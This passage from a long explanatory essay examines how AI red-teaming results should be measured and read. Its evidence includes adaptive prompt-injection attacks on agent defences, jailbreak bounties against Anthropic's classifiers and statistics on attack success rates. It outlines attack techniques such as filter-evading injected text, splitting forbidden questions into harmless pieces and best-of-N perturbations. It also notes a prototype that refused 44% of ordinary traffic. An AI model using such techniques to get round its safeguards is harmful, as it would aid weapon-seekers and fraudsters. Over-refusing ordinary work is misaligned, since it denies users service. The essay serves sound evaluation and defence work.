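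Zhan and colleagues tailored each attack to the defence it faced. To get past a filter, they optimised the injected text both to make the agent obey it and to make the filter classify it as harmless. One filter had caught 61% of the original attacks, but it caught only 1% of the new ones on one agent and 10% on the other. Another defence used a language model to paraphrase all incoming text, which was meant to scramble any carefully chosen wording. Zhan and colleagues got around it by writing text that would turn into the attack when paraphrased.

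Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. Without a defence, the Llama-based agent had fallen to ordinary attacks in only 9% of cases. So a low attack success rate without a defence isn't good evidence of strength either.

The experiment is less informative about commercial systems because its models, at seven or eight billion parameters, were small even then, its sample of 100 cases was modest, and a fraudster will rarely have access to the full internals of a company's assistant. It does show that other methods can also expose the weakness Nasr and colleagues found.

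*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested the effect of letting an attacker try again. Language models attack agents in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds in each. The attacking model reads each response and changes its approach, while the agent has no memory of earlier rounds.

When Jain and colleagues counted only the first round, between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded. After 15 rounds with the same scenarios and models, 8.3% to 19.0% had succeeded, depending on the agent's model. A vendor who tested only the first round could therefore have reported near-perfect security.

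These rates are well below those of Nasr and colleagues. This may be partly because the agents ran on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the number of attempts probably matters too. Nasr and colleagues' successful searches against an undefended GPT-5 Mini needed a median of 58 queries, so a limit of 15 would have stopped most of them.

Averages can also mislead a company choosing between models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.3% of its battles and GPT-5.4 lost 11.1%, which Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. Yet in one scenario Opus lost 60% and GPT-5.4 only 7%. The samples for a single scenario are small, but the 95% confidence intervals, 36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4, don't overlap. If that scenario resembled paying invoices, Opus would be the wrong choice for a company automating that task, despite its better average.

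Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a red team that automates its work with a single model will miss attacks that another would have found. Jain and colleagues also released 18,422 battles from the final rounds of an open competition. Developers can study the attacks in them, but using them as a fixed list would create another static test. *Adaptive Adversaries* includes a replay experiment that tests separately whether a saved attack works again on the same model and whether it works on a different one.

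### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Most of the defences above came from research papers, and their developers had no chance to repair them between attacks. Anthropic has tested one family of safeguards repeatedly, in public and in private, and has published the failures as well as the successes.

The safeguards are classifiers, models that sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution, and has a language model produce many examples of each kind. It trains the classifiers on those examples. In the original design, one classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

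In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent universal jailbreaks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a system's safeguards across most or all forbidden requests of a given kind. They argue that these jailbreaks are the most dangerous kind, because an untrained person trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

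In a private bounty, Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. They knew how the system was built. Their task was to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and a universal jailbreak was worth up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate the effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and warn that this may be an overestimate because it relies partly on the testers' own reports.

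None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Many of the best-scoring reports scored well because of how answers were graded, for example by drawing out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. One report seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let some text through after the classifier had triggered. Sharma and colleagues blame the implementation, not the classifier. An attacker could exploit such an error either way, which is a good reason for red teams to test the whole deployed system.

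But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have sold it. Stopping attacks is much easier for a system that refuses that much.

Anthropic then built a more practical version. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. No single technique in that test answered all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the new version would also resist universal jailbreaks.

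In a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind the classifiers, probably the practical version. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. All of them passed the first question. Nobody passed the eighth in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of whom had a universal jailbreak.

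Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Another of the four had a method that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

Public participants beat, within a week, a system that had done well against 10,000 automated attacks. The private testers had spent more hours on the prototype and failed, but their task was harder. The prototype refused far more requests, and the testers got feedback on a single submission and then one retry. The public participants had an automatic grader that marked every attempt. Anthropic points out that a criminal would have no such grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated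 users who repeatedly triggered them.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal of the private bounty. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues reply with a simple calculation. If making a weapon takes ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6%. The 60% figure was their best tester's success rate. They present the calculation as an illustration and admit that real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

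Willison seems to be right that partial results matter. Someone who gets six answers can look up a seventh in a library and try another jailbreak for the eighth, as two of the public winners did. Some attacks, such as a false invoice, need only one success, so the difficulty of a universal break doesn't protect the defender against them. A report on a safeguard should therefore give the number of partial breaks as well as universal ones, as Sharma and colleagues did.

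### Later versions and later breaks

Anthropic continued to attack its own system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that testers found in the original design. Attackers could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier that saw only the answer would not recognise it.

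The remedy was an "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. It worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, the researchers added a cheaper classifier that checks everything first and passes only what looks suspicious to the exchange classifier. In the final version, this first check is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost nothing to the running cost.

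Human testers attacked all four versions, for maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. A "serious break" in the table is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Figures for computing use are relative to the original design.

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
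|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version is more secure than the original without refusing more requests. It costs less than a twentieth as much to run and refuses about one request in 2,000.

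The evidence for greater strength is thinner. The production version had one serious break in 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. At the two-stage version's rate, that many attempts would have produced fewer than two serious breaks, so the difference could easily be luck. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward and giving testers practice questions and the marking scheme.

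The results for the two-stage version also depended on who tested it. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for it, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. A customer who saw only the bounty's result would have overestimated the system's strength.

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two successful jailbreaks on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. Someone trying to make a weapon might therefore get past the classifiers and receive faulty instructions. Cunningham and colleagues don't rely on this loss of accuracy, because the large gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce it.

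### How long it takes an expert

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Evaluators can compare that time with the time an attacker has available, which they can't do with a success rate.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took experts about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

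This is a large improvement in half a year, but it doesn't make a system secure against a determined attacker. RAND's second category of attacker, one capable professional with several weeks, would have far more than the seven hours needed if he were as skilled as AISI's experts. AISI also says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

The gains also vary by provider and type of request. Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the institute, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some providers' latest models took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Requests that companies had put less effort into blocking took about ten minutes. He uses this to explain why people often post a new model's offensive output online soon after its developer reports that it is robust. The report can still be accurate, because it describes the requests the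 developer worked hardest to block.

Hours of expert work may also become a poor measure of how hard a system is to break if programs take over that work. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a program needs computing time more than expertise.

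### Why some safeguards have held up better

The two bodies of evidence seem to conflict. Most of the published defences against prompt injection failed within a few dozen queries. But the time experts needed to break safeguards against help with weapons rose from minutes to hours, and bounty testers spent more than a thousand hours on Anthropic's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Several differences between the two problems probably explain this.

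A chemical weapons classifier can screen by subject. Anthropic's classifiers can refuse nearly every question about making nerve agents and inconvenience few customers. A filter in front of the accounts assistant can't screen this way, because the accounts department has to process invoices and a fraudulent request to pay one looks much like an honest one. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail.

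The attackers' tasks also differ. The weapon maker in Anthropic's tests needs detailed answers to eight questions, while the fraudster needs only one payment. If Anthropic had counted any one answer as a defeat, its classifiers would have failed in the first hours of the public challenge.

Money and persistence also affect how well a defence holds up. Anthropic offered cash rewards for breaking its classifiers, and hundreds of people tried. When the classifiers failed, Anthropic rebuilt them. Researchers typically publish a defence and move on, so others who attack it a year later are attacking the original version. Nasr and colleagues might have found lower attack success rates if each defence's developers had been able to study the attacks and revise the defence, though the attackers would then have had another turn too.

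For a company that buys a model, strong safeguards on one subject are therefore poor evidence of strong safeguards on another. A developer may have spent thousands of hours making its model refuse questions about nerve gas and none on false invoices. An accounts assistant built on that model would inherit the refusals, but suppliers are unlikely to ask it about nerve gas. The company would still have to find out how many emails it takes to get a false invoice paid.

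## What a clean result proves

Testers send the accounts assistant 1,000 malicious emails, and none gets a payment through. How confidently the company can conclude from this clean result that malicious emails rarely succeed depends on how many emails the testers sent, how they chose them and what they counted as a success.

### From no successes to an upper bound

In the simplest case, every email has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and the emails are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. One email fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* emails all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, a test with 1,000 emails would be clean about four times in 100,000, so the clean result practically rules out a rate of 1%. It doesn't rule out 0.1%, because at that rate 37% of such tests would be clean.

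Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They look for the success rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The solution is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

and this is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For 1,000 emails it is 0.30%. This figure is the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be zero, but if it were above 0.30%, at least 95% of such tests would have found a successful attack.

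A rate below the bound can still be dangerous. An assistant that fails on 0.03% of emails will pass a 1,000-email test 74% of the time, but a gang that sends it 10,000 emails will get at least one payment 95% of the time. Testers would need about 584,000 emails without a failure to show by this method that such a gang has less than a 5% chance of getting a payment.

The company needs far fewer test emails if it only wants to make fraud unprofitable. Each false invoice cost the gang €2, so the gang lost money once fewer than one in 950 got through. About 2,850 test emails without a success would put the upper bound on the success rate below that level.

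Published clean results often come from much smaller tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 2.3%. That is a good result, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that anyone has solved prompt injection in browsers.

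The automated jailbreak test in *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) is smaller still, with 25 cases. All nine models tested failed it to some degree. If a model had passed all 25, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 11%. The paper also warns that a single run is not enough. Running the 25 cases 40 times would produce 1,000 attempts but still cover only 25 attacks.

### When a thousand attempts are really five

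Repeating a test is useful only if something changes between attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) identifies two possible sources of change: random variation in the prompt and randomness in the target or its defences. Neither is present when a tester sends the same email 1,000 times to a mail filter with fixed rules, so the tester learns no more than they would from sending it once.

Rewording the email may not help much either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

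The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained against. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

The researchers' explanation is that a tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, tends to reuse it. Both tools include checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters. The final test had only 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because simple attacks had already worked on them. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of their four setups.

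The same repetition can weaken a clean result. If the 1,000 emails sent to the accounts assistant are rewordings of five tricks, and the assistant treats every version of a trick alike, *n* is closer to five than to 1,000, and the upper bound for five attempts is 45%.

Even with 1,000 different tricks, the bound applies only to emails like the ones in the test, and attackers choose what they send. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If the testers sent only ordinary-looking invoices, their result doesn't show how the assistant would handle such a passage.

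The result of a test can depend heavily on the attacker. OpenAI had human red-teamers and GPT-Red, its automated attacker, attack an older model, GPT-5.1, in the same kind of prompt-injection scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. So in most of the scenarios where the humans failed, a clean result would have reflected the limits of the humans more than the strength of the model.

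Attackers also learn from failures, as the adaptive attacks on published defences showed. Suppose only one of about 4,000 tricks works. An attacker who tries them in random order will need about 2,000 attempts on average. If each reply let him rule out half of the remaining tricks, he would need about 12. Real replies are rarely that informative, but any useful feedback reduces the number of attempts he needs. Once he finds an email that works, he can share it with other attackers.

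For these reasons, the calculation with independent attempts usually makes the defender look safer than it is. Other circumstances favour the defender. For example, someone at the company might notice 10,000 strange emails, block the senders and repair the weakness before the gang finds an email that works. A company that relies on this should test it by leaving the monitoring on during part of the exercise and counting how many emails the testers can send before anyone reacts.

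On 9 September, OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on the model's tests and risks, says that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### How success grows with repeated attempts

When some attacks succeed, researchers can measure how quickly the success rate rises with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes the attack success rate for one attempt from the rate within *N* attempts. The latter is the pass@k measure averaged over many harmful requests.

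An early study of this growth was *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). The attack is crude. A program makes random changes to a request, such as altering its characters, and sends version after version until one gets a harmful answer. The researchers found that the success rate (ASR) rose with the number of samples *N* roughly according to a power law:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are numbers that the researchers fit to each model. With invented values of 4 and 0.3, the attack would succeed on 2% of requests after one sample, 37% after 100 and 78% after 10,000. The fitted curve let the researchers forecast the success of a long attack from a tenth of the samples. The forecast was less reliable for some models, including GPT-4o, where success seemed to rise faster than the power law predicted.

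Anthropic's system cards contain the same kind of measurements for prompt injection. The table compares them with the rate expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the figures for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

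| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't show how much Anthropic's models improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same benchmark, and Opus 5 resisted its attacks better. The setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

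The reported rates rise more slowly than the simple formula predicts, most clearly after 100 or 200 attempts. The likely reason is that some goals are much harder to reach than others. If 50 of 100 goals are impossible and the other 50 each have a 2% chance of success per attempt, the average chance is 1%, so the formula predicts success on 98% of the goals after 400 attempts. The attacker would actually reach almost all of the 50 possible goals, or about 50% of the total.

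This helps a defender only if the attacker needs one of the hard goals. A fraud gang doesn't care which false invoice the assistant pays, so it will look for the easiest one, and the average success rate over all goals underestimates its chances.

The same variation between goals helps explain the power law. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* gives each request its own unknown success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes. Averaging over many requests can produce a power law even though no single request follows one. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), researchers have used such a model to extrapolate from 100 samples to 1,000.

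*Escaping Alignment* disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. Other researchers had seen the curve speed up to exponential growth at large *N*, but the paper attributes this to the limited size of the datasets. Forecasts far beyond the tested number of attempts are therefore risky. After a clean result they are impossible, because there is no curve to fit until at least one attack succeeds.

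### What OpenAI and Gray Swan report

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on known attacks and no rates for repeated attempts, according to a comparison by VentureBeat. In an update of 3 August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which come from the user, and 3.77% of indirect ones, which arrive in material such as an email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they are not the probability of a breach in use.

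OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol were better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The second figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads suppliers' emails, and it means that almost three in 100 indirect attacks succeeded.

A buyer can't conclude from that 2.87% and Opus 5's 2.0% that the two models are about equally secure. The figure for Opus 5 is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's is a rate per attempt against a different set of attacks. On the benchmark where Opus 5 scored 2.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol, the older OpenAI model, scored 20.0% within 15 attempts. Nobody could have calculated that 20.0% from OpenAI's own 3.77%, since 15 independent attempts at that rate would give an attacker a 44% chance of succeeding at least once.

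Buyers can compare models more easily when one outside organisation runs the same test on all of them. Gray Swan has launched a public tracker that does this, and says it pays for the tests itself. iAfrica reported that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, was 94.3%.

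In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model performed at least as well as the older Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. Such a comparison is easier to interpret than one between companies, because the same developer tested both models.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They point out that nobody running a medical trial would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old treatment, but they found comparisons of this kind in well-known papers on jailbreaks.

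One such paper reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for GCG, the program that attaches optimised strings to a request. Generation Exploitation took 392 responses to each request and chose the most promising, while GCG optimised its string for 500 steps and then took one response. If each try has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, 392 tries will produce at least one 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% may therefore come more from the number of responses than from the method.

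Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B each request unchanged 50 times, with the randomness of the answers turned up. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two figures come from different judges (the people or programs that decide whether an attack succeeded), so they aren't strictly comparable either, but an elaborate jailbreak ought to beat plain repetition by more than five percentage points.

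The goals can be wrong too. That earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

The accounts assistant shows how much the method of counting matters. The testers prepare 20 false invoices and write 50 emails in support of each, 1,000 in all. A strict judge counts an attack as successful only if money leaves the account, while a lenient one also counts a reply in which the assistant agrees to pay.

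| Judge | Share of emails that succeeded | Share of invoices with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Lenient | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

All four percentages describe the same assistant on the same day. A vendor that reported 1.2% would look far better than one that reported 55%, even if both sold the same product.

Judges apply different rules, and they also make mistakes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent unchanged requests several times each. The success rate was 100% when a program only checked for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model evaluated the answers. The researchers' informal reading put it at 42%.

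A judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which exactly half the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. Out of 100 attacks on the first system, the judge correctly counts 38 of the 50 successes and wrongly counts 8 failures as successes, for a total of 46. On the second, it correctly counts 45 and wrongly counts 15, for a total of 60, which makes the second system look much weaker.

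A judge that misses successful attacks can also turn a failed test into a clean one. If it misses 24% of them at random, as it does on the first system, the upper bound after 1,000 clean attempts rises only from 0.30% to about 0.39%. The error is much larger when the misses follow a pattern. For example, a judge that checks only immediate replies will miss every delayed attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define success precisely and to report the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method. Their criticism doesn't apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since one working attack proves a flaw exists, whatever its success rate.

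### Estimating what two teams missed

A company that wants to know how many flaws remain can hire two teams to look for them separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws in the accounts assistant and the second finds 15, including 5 that the first team also found. Together they have found 30 different flaws.

The second team found 5 of the first team's 20 flaws, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all the flaws in the system, its 15 are a quarter of the total, so the total is 60 and the two teams together missed 30. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 ÷ 5. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing what share of a second catch is marked.

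The estimate depends on several assumptions, and red-team exercises often break them.

- Both teams test the same system. If the company repairs the first team's flaws before the second team starts, the overlap disappears and the formula has no answer. The company should keep an unrepaired copy for the second team.
- The teams work independently. If both use the same attack tool, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. If one team telephones clerks while the other writes prompts, they will have little in common and the estimate may be too high.
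- The teams agree on what counts as one flaw. If they list every rewording separately, they may fail to notice that they found the same trick.
- For at least one team, every flaw is equally easy to find. This is almost never true.

The last assumption can distort the estimate the most. Suppose the assistant has 10 obvious flaws and 540 obscure ones. The first team finds 8 obvious flaws and 12 obscure ones, and the second finds 6 and 9. By chance, their lists should share about 5 obvious flaws and almost no obscure ones. The company would see the same figures as before, 20 and 15 with 5 in common, and estimate 60 flaws in a system that has 550.

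A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. With 3 flaws in common instead of 5, the estimate would be 100, and with 8 it would be about 38. The company should therefore treat 30 missed flaws as a rough figure, and probably a low one, because both teams are likely to start with the flaws that are easiest to find. The count also doesn't measure how serious the missed flaws are, and one that lets an attacker change a supplier's bank account would matter more than thirty that make the assistant write "pineapple".

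## Whether any AI system can be proof against red-teaming

When a vendor calls its accounts assistant "red-team proof", the phrase could have any of three meanings.

- No attack exists. Of all the emails that anyone could write, none would get a false invoice paid.
- A stated team found no attack. The testers had a certain number of weeks and a certain kind of access, and they did not get a false invoice paid.
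- No successful attack can cause a stated harm. An email may fool the model completely, but the assistant still can't pay out more than, say, €5,000 in a day.

A red-team test that finds no successful attack shows only that the team that ran it failed to break the system. Showing that no attack exists requires a mathematical proof, because nobody can try every possible email. A claim that an assistant cannot cause a specific harm depends mostly on the ordinary software around the model, which engineers can read and test. That claim could be true even if a tester can fool the model within an hour.

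### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, first author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. He uses "guardrails" to mean safeguards of every kind, from prompt filters to approval workflows. He set out the proof in a 2025 preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026.

1. A policy divides all possible prompts into those it allows and those it blocks.
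2. Everything an AI system does is computation, so its guardrails work like a program that checks proofs. This checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
3. Prompts can have any length, so the policy blocks infinitely many. If there were a longest one, an attacker could make a longer one by adding a harmless request about the weather in front and telling the model to ignore it.
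4. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many blocked prompts *x*, it is true that every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits.
5. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof that some *x* needs a program longer than *n* bits, the search prints that *x* and stops. The search program consists of fixed code plus the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. With 10,000 bits of fixed code and an *n* of one million, it is about 10,020 bits long.
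6. If the search ever printed an *x*, a program of 10,020 bits would have printed something that provably needs more than a million. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.
7. Therefore, Vassilev concludes, some prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system.

The trick resembles the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters", which defines that integer in 57 letters. In 1974, Gregory Chaitin applied the same reasoning to program lengths to prove a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

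That reasoning is sound, but the conclusion about jailbreaks doesn't follow from it. The checker can't prove how long a program must be to print *x*. A filter can block *x* without this information, and every *x* in the proof is a prompt that the policy already blocks. Earlier in the preprint, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement to check: that *x* is unacceptable under the policy. Showing that the checker must miss some true statements of that kind would be a result about security, but the proof uses the statement about program length instead.

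### Usefulness, length and cost

An assistant that refuses every email is useless but completely robust, and it shows the gap in Vassilev's argument. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so all the reasoning about program lengths applies to it. Vassilev's conclusion would then mean that some email gets past an assistant that refuses all email, which is impossible.

Vassilev's proof does not assume that the system must answer harmless prompts. It would need that premise if he replied that nobody would deploy a system that doesn't answer them and that he is concerned with systems people use.

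Real systems also limit the length of a prompt. Vassilev offers another theorem for this case, with the same search program, but here the length of the fixed code matters. If the limit is a million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), the longest prompt is about four million characters, or 32 million bits. A program can print any prompt by containing it, so no prompt needs a program much longer than 32 million bits. The search program has to be shorter than that to produce the contradiction.

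The search program has to contain the filter in order to check which prompts the policy blocks. A few pages of rules fit easily, but a filter that is itself a language model with a billion parameters takes up billions of bits. The argument fails for this kind of filter, which many companies use, unless someone finds a far shorter description of the model.

If the number of possible prompts is finite, and the text alone determines which are harmful, a complete list of the harmful ones would in principle be a perfect filter. Nobody could write that list down, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000,000 different million-token prompts. Vassilev notes that Earth doesn't have enough resources to go through every prompt that fits in a real system. This is a good reason to distrust a vendor who claims to have tested every prompt, but it doesn't prove that every filter misses a harmful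 one, since a single rule can block any number of prompts.

Even a valid proof that an attack exists would not show how hard the attack is to find. The right password opens any login page, but the page can still be secure because a long random password takes too long to guess. Language models are easier to attack because many different wordings may work and the model's replies help attackers search. The evidence for this comes from the experiments with adaptive attacks, not from Vassilev's theorem.

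Vassilev accepts the point about the resources an attack takes. He writes that his proof doesn't show how to construct an attack, and in NIST's June 2026 announcement he says the goal is to make new attacks take more resources to find than attackers have. He recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update guardrails against them, and that companies prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. This advice is good even if the proof fails. The announcement also claims that every AI system has some prompt that would make it break its rules, which is more than the proof establishes.

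### Theorems about useful systems

Other researchers have proved limits on defenses that must also keep the model useful. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a wrapper, software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. They give every prompt a danger score and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. A good wrapper would leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites and make every prompt safe. They prove that no wrapper can do all three.

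To see why, imagine a smooth series of prompts whose danger score rises to the threshold. The wrapper leaves every prompt below the threshold unchanged. Because similar prompts must get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged, even though that prompt doesn't count as safe.

A prompt exactly at the threshold is a very mild failure. To prove that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the danger rises steeply enough in some direction. Emails probably do not form a smooth series either, since changing even one letter is a jump. For a finite set of prompts, they prove only that a wrapper that makes everything safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. A company would probably have little reason to object if those prompts were two fraudulent emails and the wrapper turned both into a blank page.

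Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. This makes an error in the logic very unlikely, but it can't show that the assumptions fit real products. They list many defences that their theorem doesn't cover, including safety training, filters that block a prompt outright, filters on the model's output and human review. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the accounts assistant's main defences, which are a mail filter that blocks messages and a clerk who approves large payments.

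*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that can block prompts but must let through almost all innocent ones, which excludes a filter that refuses everything. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, since a company with a filter as powerful as the model might as well use the filter instead of the model.

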